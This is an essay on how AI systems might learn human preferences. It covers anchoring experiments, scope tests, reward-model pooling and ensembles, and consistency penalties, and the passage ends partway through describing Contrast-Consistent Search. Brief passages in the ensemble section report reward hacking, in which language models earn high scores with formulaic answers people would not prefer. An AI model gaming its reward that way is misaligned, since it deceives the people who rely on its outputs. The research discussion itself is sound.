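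*One-step hypothetical preferences*, an essay on how an AI system could learn what people value, makes a similar case using translators, who know a great deal that they can't find by introspection but can use as soon as someone gives them a sentence to translate. The author proposes asking people short, new questions, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, and estimating their first reactions. The author expects these reactions to vary with wording and timing, and to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday questions do, but not to be random. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people into a choice that they then stick to, the author answered that they do a bit of both.

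The comparison with grammar suggests what to check. We trust speakers' judgements about a sentence because different speakers mostly agree and because they give the same verdict at different times of day. Similarly, a reaction to the forgotten fortnight is evidence about its value to the extent that it depends on the fortnight and not on how the question came up. Psychologists and economists have tested whether reactions to other unfamiliar things depend on how the question comes up.

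### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

Slovic (1995) argues in *The construction of preference* that people often construct their preferences while answering. Part of his evidence is that methods that should give the same ranking give different ones. For example, many people choose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but ask a higher price for the second gamble when they sell the two separately.

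A person's choices can look like preferences even if she stores no values. *Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) models a person who remembers only which options she found acceptable in which situations, and who relies most on situations that offered options similar to the current ones. Suppose Cardiff was available equally often for a customer's family trips and romantic trips, and she accepted it for 80% of the family trips and 20% of the romantic ones when it was available. If the current brochure makes her give family trips three quarters of the weight, Cardiff's acceptability is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.65. If a different brochure reverses the weights, its acceptability is 0.35. She has no memories of choosing or refusing a forgotten fortnight, so her history alone doesn't determine its acceptability.

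*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments on how people answer in this position. In the simplest, 55 business students looked at six products and said whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they named the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of 56 dollars for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest numbers offered 16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

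A keyboard has a market price that students might half remember, so the next experiments used something with no market. In one, 132 students heard a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others considered the same question for 50 cents, and the rest got no such question. A starting number like this is called an anchor. All the students then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, answering three times for each duration. After each answer, a computer drew a price at random. If the price was higher than the student's figure, she heard the sound and received that price, and if it was lower, she heard nothing and earned nothing. Her figure affected whether she heard the sound but not how much she received for it, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

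The students who had considered 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. This gap didn't shrink over the nine rounds. But the average price across the three groups rose with duration, from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 49 for 30 seconds and 66 for a minute. The ratios between the prices for different durations were about the same whatever the anchor.

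The order of the questions had a similar effect. In another experiment, 90 students priced sounds ten times as long, half of them starting with the shortest and half with the longest. These were their average prices:

| Length of sound | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Each column makes sense on its own. But the students who started with the shortest sound wanted slightly more for 100 seconds of it than the other students wanted for 300.

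To explain this, Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices and no exact value within it. Someone who has to answer a question about a price inside the range gives some answer, then treats it as a precedent. They tested this on 44 students with three different sounds. Half considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and half considered the same amounts in reverse. By the third sound, everyone had seen all three numbers, but the students who had just considered 90 cents asked for 45 cents, while those who had started with 90 asked for 63. The first number therefore still mattered more than the latest one, even though it had come with a different sound.

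Agreement between people doesn't solve the problem either. When groups of six to eight students bid against each other to earn money by listening to sounds, the bids within each group moved closer together. But groups that had started from a dollar remained well above those that had started from 10 cents, with average payments per sound of 59 cents and 8 cents respectively. A preference learner that treated agreement among its judges as a sign of accuracy would have accepted both prices as accurate.

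These results matter for a ranking because an anchor can move a whole set of new outcomes up or down without changing the order within the set. Suppose that after a low anchor a customer offers 200 dollars for a forgotten week, 300 for a forgotten fortnight and 400 for a forgotten month. After a high anchor she would have offered 400, 600 and 800. Both sets of answers are coherent, and both rank the month first and the week last. But if she would pay 500 dollars for a remembered weekend in Cardiff, all three forgotten holidays rank below it in the first set, while the fortnight and the month rank above it in the second.

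Comparisons may be safer than prices. The students who had priced the long sounds also ranked one of them among other nuisances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk, and the anchor had no detectable effect on that ranking. It also had no detectable effect on whether people preferred a sound to having a finger squeezed in a vice, though only 44 people made that choice, too few to exclude a moderate effect. But an anchor did have a large effect in another experiment without prices, in which 59 people said how long a sound they would endure to avoid drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of sound accepted up to 82 seconds on average, and those who had first considered three minutes accepted up to 162 seconds.

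### How well the results replicate

Later researchers have mostly found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the experiment on products three times with about 80 students each. In the original, the correlation between a student's anchor and her price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. When Fudenberg and colleagues asked what students would pay, all six correlations were slightly negative. When they asked for selling prices, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. They also tried simple lotteries, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, and found no anchoring effect. They think anchoring is real but small, and disappears when people are familiar with what they are pricing.

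Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with the scream on 116 students in Bologna. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 25 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 20. The difference was 29%, compared with 50% in the original, and wasn't statistically significant. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.71), compared with about 0.94 in the original.

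Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) objected in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that such a wide interval allows for either no effect or a fairly large one. Only 76 of the students were given one of the two anchors. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor could lower them very little. Maniadis and colleagues themselves advise against drawing firm conclusions from one experiment, and they couldn't compare the two sets of answers directly because the original data no longer exist.

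Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, investigated why studies of product prices disagree. They varied whether the anchor came from a social security number or a random draw, and whether people answered in a classroom or a laboratory. Anchoring occurred throughout, at a strength near the middle of earlier results. These differences in procedure didn't explain why some studies had missed it, but the range of the anchors relative to the prices people would normally give did matter. Maniadis's meta-analysis of 53 studies also found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

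The evidence is mixed on whether paying people for honest answers reduces anchoring. Maniadis detected no difference between studies with and without financial incentives. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis covering many kinds of judgement, reports evidence that incentives and obviously random anchors weaken or remove the effect.

Anchors therefore probably move people's prices, though by much less than a factor of three. Most of this evidence concerns things sold in shops, where familiarity may well make people less susceptible to anchors. For things with no market price, the results are mixed. Yoon and colleagues cite surveys in which higher anchors raised the amounts people said they would pay for public benefits, such as protecting seabirds from oil spills. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which an anchor had no effect on the payment people wanted for drinking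 something that tasted bad. The forgotten fortnight has no familiar price either, so the agency can't assume that the effect will be small.

### What a scope test can catch

Economists use scope tests as a standard check on answers about unfamiliar goods. In a contingent valuation survey, interviewers ask people what they would pay for a public benefit such as a clean lake, and a scope test checks whether they would pay more for more of it. Ariely and colleagues cite a study by Kahneman and Knetsch in which people offered about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all the polluted lakes in the province.

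Whether people pass a scope test can depend on whether each person judges one quantity or both. Frederick and Fischhoff asked about small and large quantities of ordinary groceries such as toilet paper and tuna. The difference in price was two and a half times as large when the same person priced both quantities as when different people priced one each. Someone who prices both can see that they differ and adjust one answer to the other. The students with the headphones did this too, so they passed the scope test within each group, whatever number they had started from. To pass when pricing both quantities, a person only has to notice the difference and believe that it matters.

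A test that compares answers from different people, each asked only one question, is harder to pass because nobody has an earlier answer to adjust. The students' first answers passed it, since they asked for $3.78 to hear 100 seconds and $5.16 to hear 600. The price rose only about 37% for a sound six times as long, but coherence doesn't require price to rise in proportion to length, since the second hundred seconds of a scream may be less annoying than the first.

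A scope test also assumes that more is better, which coherence doesn't require. A customer might offer the same price for a forgotten month as for a forgotten week because she thinks neither leaves her with anything. She would fail the test without being incoherent.

Seeing two options together can also change which one people prefer. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, while the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who considered each candidate separately rated the first higher, but people who saw both preferred the second. A number of jobs is hard to judge without another to compare it with. Seeing both numbers may make people's judgments better informed, or it may make them focus too much on jobs because the numbers are easy to compare. Procedure invariance, the requirement that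 equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking, counts against having both rankings but doesn't favour either.

Surveys of this kind have other weaknesses that a scope test wouldn't reveal. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, mention complaints that the questionnaires leave out important information and measure what people intend rather than what they do.

### Whether practice helps

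The economist Charles Plott is more hopeful, proposing in his discovered preference hypothesis that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find them. At first they respond impulsively and make mistakes. With experience and real incentives, their choices become more considered, and eventually they also take account of how other people will behave. On this view, the customer's tenth answer about a forgotten fortnight might be a good guide to what they prefer, even though their first is a poor one.

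*Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* (1999) endorses the organisation theorist James March's view that people discover their values best by choosing and experimenting. Interviewing people about an experience they can't picture is a poor substitute.

Ian Bateman and colleagues (2008) tested Plott's hypothesis against coherent arbitrariness in a survey about unfamiliar goods. They asked each person for several valuations in turn. For each one, the person accepted or refused a price and then considered a second price, higher if she had accepted and lower if she had refused. In earlier surveys of this type, the first price had often anchored the second answer. Bateman and colleagues found that such anomalies faded as people gained experience with the questions. They rejected both the idea that people arrive with ready-made values and the idea that an arbitrary anchor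 permanently determines their answers.

This is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which the anchor's effect did not shrink over nine rounds of listening. One possible explanation is that practice teaches people how the questions work, which removes mistakes in answering, and may also teach them how much they care about the good. The students with the headphones had little left to learn about the sound after the first 30 seconds, so hearing it again gave them no new reason to change a price they had already named.

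If one person's answers become more consistent, that is weak evidence that she has discovered a preference. Coherent arbitrariness predicts the same change, because once she has given an answer, she can make later ones consistent with it. It would be better evidence if customers who started from different anchors ended up at the same price, though they might still have acquired the same new preference rather than discovered an old one.

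Practice faces a further obstacle with the forgotten fortnight, because a customer who has taken the trip doesn't remember it and so can't say whether it was worth the money. She could fill in a questionnaire on the tenth day in Bangkok, and would probably say she was having a lovely time. But the agency can use that answer as the value of the trip only if it has already decided that enjoyment counts in full whether or not she remembers it.

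### When someone cannot compare

Some customers may have no preference between the forgotten fortnight and a weekend in Cardiff, yet not be indifferent between them. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that anyone has definite preferences over every possible pair of options, or even over all the films on a streaming service.

EJT's test with the Fabergé egg, known as the small-improvement test, can help distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. If a customer is still torn after the agency adds a 20-dollar voucher to the fortnight, she may have a preferential gap, or she may not have thought the voucher was worth considering. The agency can increase the voucher until she chooses. A customer who is still torn at 150 dollars probably wasn't indifferent at the start, and the amount at which she chooses gives a rough idea of how wide the gap is.

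The test can't easily distinguish a gap from uncertainty. She may have a preference that she would recognise after a week's thought, in which case more time or information will help. She also has to see the voucher as a clear improvement. Money usually is one, but an extra forgotten day might not be.

If the agency allows only two answers, its data will show none of this. Suppose a customer can't compare three holidays and flips a coin for each pair. There are eight possible results and only two form a cycle, so her choices look complete and transitive 75% of the time. If she remembers her first two choices and makes the third fit them, her choices are always transitive. Strohmaier and Messerli describe how the threat of violating transitivity can create a preference in this way. A reader who prefers Shakespeare to Goethe and Melville to Shakespeare may come to prefer Melville to Goethe to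 stay consistent. Researchers who test language models with forced choices face the same difficulty.

A reward model trained on forced choices also ranks options that people can't compare. Suppose customers who can't compare the fortnight with Cardiff split evenly when they have to choose, whether or not the fortnight comes with the voucher. But 90% of them choose the fortnight with the voucher over the one without. No set of scores fits all three results, because the even splits would require both versions of the fortnight to have the same score as Cardiff. If we set Cardiff's score at 0 and fit a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison, the fortnight gets a score of about 0.58 with the voucher and −0.58 without it. This places Cardiff between the two fortnights, although no customer ranked it there. The model also predicts that 64% of customers will choose the fortnight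 with the voucher over Cardiff, although only half do.

### How the agency could ask

The agency can learn more if it treats its own questions as part of the experiment. It should assign customers at random to different anchors and wordings, so that it can measure how much these matter. This takes more people than the published studies might suggest. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the number of customers needed for each anchor is roughly

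$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

Detecting an effect as large as the original one for the sounds (0.94) requires 18 customers per anchor, but detecting one as small as in the Bologna replication (0.26) requires 232.

If the average price is 300 dollars after one anchor and 380 after another, the agency should record at least that range. Recording 340 dollars with a small margin of error would be a mistake, because asking more customers makes each average more precise without closing the gap between them.

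Each comparison should offer four answers: one holiday, the other, "equally good" and "cannot compare". Customers who say they can't compare should get the small-improvement test and be asked why. The agency should explain the pill to anyone who doesn't understand how it works, but a customer who understands it and is still torn has told the agency that she doesn't rank these two holidays. Others may refuse to trade one thing for another, however much they are offered. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied such refusals, including the view that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. Asking people to think of counterexamples had some effect, so the agency shouldn't treat every refusal as final.

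The agency should then ask the same customers again after some practice, preferably weeks later and with a different anchor. If they have forgotten their first answers by then, agreement between the two interviews means more than agreement between two questions on one page. The agency should also show them some options separately and some side by side, since people may value a feature differently when they have nothing to compare it with.

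Reasons are worth recording because they can apply to outcomes the interviewer didn't mention. One customer might dislike the forgotten fortnight because she would have no stories to tell, and another because she doesn't trust the pill. Both could name the same price, but coming home with a diary might satisfy the first customer and wouldn't satisfy the second. The agency can test this by asking both about that version of the trip. Some reasons don't fit into a short answer, though. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that the neutral, direct questions of standard surveys are poorly suited to ethical values, and discusses indirect and narrative methods as alternatives.

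Asking people for the parts of a judgement can also reveal conflicts with their overall judgement. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two forums on long-term energy policy in West Germany, where members of the public gave intuitive judgements and also answered questions for a formal model that combined several criteria. Their intuitive judgements often conflicted with the model's results, and they were eager to resolve the inconsistencies. This is useful if they reconsider what they want, but less useful if they adopt the model's answer just because it looks more scientific. An interviewer should keep the original answers so that she can tell which ones changed.

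She also has to supply several value premises that she can't get from the customers or from coherence. To vary "irrelevant" features of the question, she has to decide which features are irrelevant. The digits of a social security number clearly are, but wording is harder to judge. "You will enjoy two weeks in Bangkok and remember nothing" and "You will come home with no idea where you have been" describe the same trip. If customers pay more after the first description, one interviewer will call the difference a framing bias and average it out, while another will say the first description reminded people of something valuable they had overlooked.

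The agency must also decide when a customer is well enough informed to judge a trip to Bangkok, and whether to ask her before she leaves, while she is there or after she has forgotten it. She might call the trip wonderful on the tenth day and a waste of money a month later, when she no longer remembers it. Both judgements could be stable, well informed and coherent with her other preferences at the time, so the agency would have to decide which one to put in the data.

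## Training a reward model with consistency checks

The agency can train a reward model on its customers' answers. The model gives each holiday a single score, so its ranking will be transitive whatever the customers said.

### What happens to a cycle

The three customers whose rankings of the cities formed a cycle could also be three groups of equal size. Two-thirds of the customers then prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok, two-thirds prefer Bangkok to Cardiff, and two-thirds prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam, and the Bradley–Terry scores are again equal.

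A theorem in Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, shows why. Let w(x) be the share of its comparisons that option x wins, averaged over its rivals, and let ŵ(x) be the share that the fitted scores predict. The fitted scores r then satisfy

$$w(x) = \hat w(x) + \lambda\, r(x)$$

for every option, where λ is a small positive number that stops the scores from growing without limit. In the example, each holiday wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so w is 1/2 for all three. If every score is 0, the model predicts an even split for every pair, and ŵ is also 1/2. The equations have only one solution, so these are the fitted scores.

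The model now predicts that customers will split evenly between Amsterdam and Bangkok, although two-thirds of them prefer Amsterdam. It would give the holidays the same scores if customers found all three equally good, or if they all shared Maurice's cycle. To tell these cases apart, the agency has to go back to the results for each pair.

### How the other options affect the ranking

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

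The count adds up an option's wins over all the others, so it depends on which options are listed. Suppose 60% of customers prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok. If these are the only two holidays, the model ranks Amsterdam first. The agency then adds the forgotten fortnight in Bangkok (N). The 60% who prefer Amsterdam put N last, and the other 40% rank Bangkok first, N second and Amsterdam last. Amsterdam wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. Bangkok wins 40% of its comparisons with Amsterdam and all of those with N, an average of 70%, so the model now ranks Bangkok first. It also predicts that only 42% of customers prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok, although 60% still do.

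A duplicate can have the same effect. If the agency lists Cardiff twice in the example with three equal groups, Bangkok's average rises to 56% and Amsterdam's falls to 44%, because Bangkok's win over Cardiff and Amsterdam's loss to it now count twice. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to options that closely resemble others, and prove that near-duplicates then hardly affect the scores. But someone has to choose how to measure resemblance. If the measure treats remembered and forgotten trips as near-copies, both get less weight because of an assumption that memory makes little difference.

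How large does a majority have to be before the pooled model simply adopts its ranking? Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that a group's ranking becomes the model's ranking if the group's share of the data is greater than

$$\frac{n - 1}{n + k}$$

Here n is the number of options, and k is the smallest number of other options that the group ranks between any two on which customers disagree. In the example with N, customers disagree about Amsterdam and Bangkok, and the majority ranks nothing between them. So k is 0 and the threshold is two-thirds, which the 60% majority doesn't reach. With ten options and k at 0, the threshold is 90%.

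The Borda count also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, while the others need the information. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing it and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average utility if people's utilities differ from the average in the same random way for every option. Without such an assumption, a developer who trains on pooled comparisons is accepting the value premise that each comparison counts as one vote, however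 strongly the voter feels.

Pooling can even reverse a preference that everybody shares. This can't happen if the model can give each option its own score, because an option everyone prefers to another also does at least as well against every other option. But a model can score new outcomes only through features they share with old ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* presents a counterexample by Ge and colleagues in which scores are weighted sums of two features. In its simulated version, 60% of voters value both features equally, while 40% dislike the first and don't care about the second. Their comparisons of the main options lead the model to give the first feature a positive weight and the second almost none. Both groups prefer another option, with 0.01 less of the first feature and 0.02 more of the second, to an existing one, but the model gives it a lower score.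 With more data, the model made this mistake more often, and eventually in every run.

### Why models that agree can come apart

Suppose a guide and a museum pass always appear together in the data, and the pair adds 2 points to a holiday's score. One training run might assign both points to the guide, another might assign one point to each feature, and a third might assign both to the pass. All three models give the same score to every holiday in the data. But in a new holiday with a guide but no museum pass, the guide adds 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on the run.

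This also happens with real reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar kinds of data. On summaries, the smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But two models from different copies disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 new responses.

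Two different picks might be about equally good, so that figure alone doesn't show much. Reward models from other copies also gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores than the model that had chosen them did, which is more telling. Reward models from the same copy gave higher scores than those from other copies, which suggests that they shared the choosing model's mistakes. Disagreement grew when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to score well with one of the reward models, because this moved the language model's responses further from the familiar data.

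A common remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them or subtracting a penalty when they disagree. The ensembles in this study did better than single models, and best when their members started from different pretrained models. They didn't eliminate reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores for responses that people wouldn't prefer. For example, when all the members overrated a formulaic answer format, the language model learned to overuse it.

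Newer work supports both parts of this result. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and the same frozen language model, so only the final scoring component differed. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. Harmless constant shifts could explain some of this variance but, according to a further check, not all of it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built from, whichever preference data they were trained on, so some of their preferences come from the base model rather than from the judges.

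*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, assuming the models are draws from a common source, such as repeated training runs. If five models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.45, but averaging does not reduce an error that all five share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four different language models to judge answers to school maths problems and trained a model on their average verdict. The trained model's accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept improving.

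Disagreement within an ensemble about the forgotten fortnight is a useful warning that the data haven't settled its score, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they have. Greco and colleagues call a preference necessary only if every value function that fits the judgements supports it, and an ensemble samples just the few functions that its training tends to find. If all its members learned from the same web pages that holidays are for making memories, they will agree that the forgotten fortnight is poor, whether or not any customer thinks so.

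### Asking in both orders

Developers can also test whether a model's judgements fit together, and train it to do better where they don't. The simplest test reverses the order of the options. If P(A, B) is the chance that a judge prefers A when A comes first, order symmetry requires

$$P(A, B) + P(B, A) = 1$$

A model that scores each response separately gives the same preference in either order, but a language model that compares two responses directly may not. Suppose it picks Amsterdam 80% of the time when Amsterdam comes first, and Bangkok 50% of the time when Bangkok comes first. These probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.3, so the model favours whichever response comes first. Developers can add the square of the 0.3 excess, 0.09, to the training loss, or run the comparison in both orders and average the results, which gives Amsterdam 65%. Eisenstein and colleagues ran their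 language-model judge eight times in each order and took the majority verdict.

The check assumes, as a value premise, that an option's position doesn't affect how good it is. This is hard to dispute for two brochures on a screen, but the order of two stops on a tour can affect how good the tour is. The check also doesn't determine which options should rank higher, since a judge that gives both options in every pair an equal chance of being better passes perfectly.

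### Rewording the same response

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models rank responses the same way when the wording changes. They applied 28 transformations to an existing set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. These included paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors, wrapping the text in quotation marks, and swapping the formats of the final results in two maths answers. The format swap alone cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

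They then trained a reward model to resist rewording. For each response y to a prompt x, they had a language model write a paraphrase ỹ, and they minimised

$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha \big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde y)\big)^2$$

where r is the model's score, s is the human rating and α is 10. Suppose the rating is 3, the response scores 3.1 and the paraphrase 2.6. The error against the rating adds only 0.01 to the loss, while the gap between the two wordings adds 2.5. The model is therefore under much more pressure to close the gap than to match the rating more closely.

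The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the better response, before and after the transformations:

| Prompts | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

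The training helped on unfamiliar forms of text for three of the four kinds of prompt. It also helped with transformations the model had never seen in training. On chat prompts, transformations other than paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 15.9 points before the training and 8.3 points after it. Oddly, the loss from paraphrase hardly changed on hard chat prompts and rose slightly on reasoning prompts.

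The training also lowered accuracy on the original text for every kind of prompt. On safety prompts, accuracy on the transformed text fell too, although the gap between the two shrank. Developers can't judge the training by the gap alone, because a model that gave every response the same score would have no gap.

When Wu and colleagues used the two reward models to choose among a language model's responses, the responses chosen by the paraphrase-trained one won up to 59% of the comparisons. That is encouraging, but the language model that judged the comparisons had also written the paraphrases.

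The value premise here is that wording and tone don't matter. In their tests, Wu and colleagues concede that putting a response in quotation marks may make its style worse, so they alter both responses in a pair and check only whether their order changes. But the training formula pushes the scores of a response and its paraphrase together even if one is blunt and the other kind. *RMGAP* (2026), another set of tests, assumes that style does matter. It contains 1,097 groups of four responses in different styles, with prompts that call for each style in turn, so a reward model that ignored style couldn't tell which response to prefer. However, *RMGAP* also words each request in three ways and treats them as equivalent, so it still assumes that the wording and tone of prompts don't matter.

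A developer can at least make the premise visible. *RightDiff* (2026) has a large language model list the differences between two responses and mark which are material, then trains a smaller reward model on those lists. It discards a list if the large model's verdict contradicts the label in the data. An agency could read and dispute such lists, but the agency would still need a reason for calling a difference material, and for a new feature there may be no label to check the large model's verdict against.

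When rewording the forgotten fortnight, a paraphraser might shorten "two weeks in Bangkok, then a pill that erases the trip" to "two weeks in Bangkok". Training would then teach the reward model that forgetting the trip doesn't make it less valuable. Wu and colleagues checked some paraphrases by hand but could not guarantee that each one kept its meaning. Even perfect paraphrases would only ensure that every description of the fortnight got the same score, without determining what that score should be.

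### Requiring more to be better

A monotonicity check penalises a model for giving a lower score to an outcome that has more of something good. Suppose the agency decides that remembering is good, and the model scores the remembered fortnight 1.2 and the forgotten one 1.5. The agency can add the square of the difference, 0.09, to the training loss. The penalty falls to zero once the scores are equal. The agency again supplies the value premise, by deciding that remembering is good.

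Even a correct assumption about direction doesn't always help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulated a seller who tries ten prices on 2,500 customers and learns how demand depends on price. One version of the seller's algorithm assumed that demand never rises with price, which was true in the simulation. Another version didn't assume this. When the best price was low, the assumption raised profit from 77% to 98% of the highest possible at those prices. When the best price was high, it lowered profit from 98% to 96%. Without the assumption, the algorithm spent too long trying high prices where its demand estimates were uncertain, which did little harm when the best price was high.

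### Penalties from representation theorems

Each of these checks covers one kind of inconsistency, but the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes penalties that cover everything a given standard of rationality requires of a set of answers. He takes them from representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain conditions exactly when some objective explains it. Examples are Afriat's theorem on purchases and de Finetti's on probabilities. A developer invents choice problems, puts them to a language model and measures how far its answers are from satisfying the conditions, which requires no human labels.

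Suppose a model is given the holidaymaker's budgets and makes the two purchases that GARP ruled out for her: 4 hours of kayaking and 3 of diving last year, then 5 and 2 this year. To measure how badly they conflict, we count a purchase as evidence of a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost at most a fraction e of the money spent. The second bundle cost 9 of the 10 tokens last year, and the first costs 11 of the 12 this year. Both count as evidence only if e is at least 11/12, so the conflict disappears below that value. The penalty is

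$$1 - \frac{11}{12} \approx 0.083$$

Training could bring this to zero by cutting this year's kayaking to three hours or to none. Both changes give coherent preferences, but they describe people who want very different holidays.

Andrews points out a flaw in the measure. If the model bought 4 hours and 40 minutes of kayaking this year and spent the rest of its tokens on diving, that bundle would have cost exactly 10 tokens last year. The choices would still violate GARP, but the penalty would be zero. Andrews shows that such ties almost never occur if the developer draws the prices at random.

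His penalty for probabilities is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to rain, 0.6 to a delayed flight and 0.2 to both. The three one-dollar bets used against the customer with the same figures guarantee the bettor 10 cents, and no other bets guarantee more per dollar. The penalty is therefore 0.1/3, or about 0.033. The model could remove it by raising the probability of both to 0.3, or by lowering the first two figures and raising the third by about 0.033 each. Insurance that pays 100 dollars if both happen would be worth 30 dollars after the first change and about 23 dollars after the second.

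Beliefs can eventually be checked against what happens, and Andrews cites a study by Paleka and colleagues in which more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Preferences can't be checked this way, because nothing that happens in Bangkok will reveal the correct value of a fortnight that the traveller forgets.

These penalties matter most for language models that make choices or output probabilities directly. A reward model would satisfy GARP automatically if it gave every bundle a fixed score, if more of at least one good always raised that score, and if it chose the highest-scoring bundle within its budget.

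Unlike the customers' records, the invented problems can include new outcomes. The agency can ask a language model about forgotten holidays as often as it likes and penalise any answers that conflict. But the model can put almost any value on a forgotten holiday and still answer coherently. Because coherence doesn't restrict the objective, Andrews wants developers to use the penalties alongside other training signals.

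The penalties also rest on assumptions. GARP requires that the model always has some use for a spare token. A third penalty, based on a theorem by Echenique and Saito, tests whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money can explain a model's investments. It would penalise someone who values money more when she is ill abroad than when she is well, or who prefers a known chance of sun to an unknown one, so a developer who uses it is treating these attitudes as mistakes. Andrews accepts that they may be reasonable and points to weaker conditions that allow them.

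The developer must also decide which answers have to agree. Andrews suggests giving the model one role at a time and testing for consistency only within that role, so its answers as a family traveller needn't match its answers as a backpacker. But a change in wording alone shouldn't change its answers. If the model would pay more for the forgotten fortnight when the description stresses the enjoyment, the difference can add to the penalty. This assumes that both descriptions fit the same holiday.

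## Letting a language model label by coherence alone

In the methods so far, people supplied labels and developers used consistency checks to improve what a model learned from them. A language model could instead do all the labelling itself. The agency would write out thousands of claims, such as "a forgotten fortnight in Bangkok is a better holiday than a weekend in Cardiff", and the model would mark each one true or false, choosing the labels that fit together best. The agency could then get labels for claims about any holiday it can describe, without asking any customers.

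Consistency alone contributes very little to this. If the only rule is that every comparison must have exactly one winner, so that "A is better than B" excludes "B is better than A", then n pairs allow 2ⁿ labellings. For a thousand pairs, that number has 302 digits. Transitivity removes most of these labellings if the agency compares every holiday with every other. Ten holidays form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion labellings, and only 3,628,800 of those are transitive. But that is the number of ways to put ten holidays in order, so every possible ranking is still available. Reversing all the labels also turns any consistent ranking into its opposite, which is just as consistent, and this is the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann's minus signs caused.

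### Searching for truth inside the model

The first well-known attempt to label by consistency concerned facts. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a language model has learned about the world even when the text it produces is false. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" (x⁺) and one answering "No" (x⁻). It reads off the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, for each statement. It then trains a probe, a small formula that converts activations into a probability p that the statement is true, to minimise

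$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

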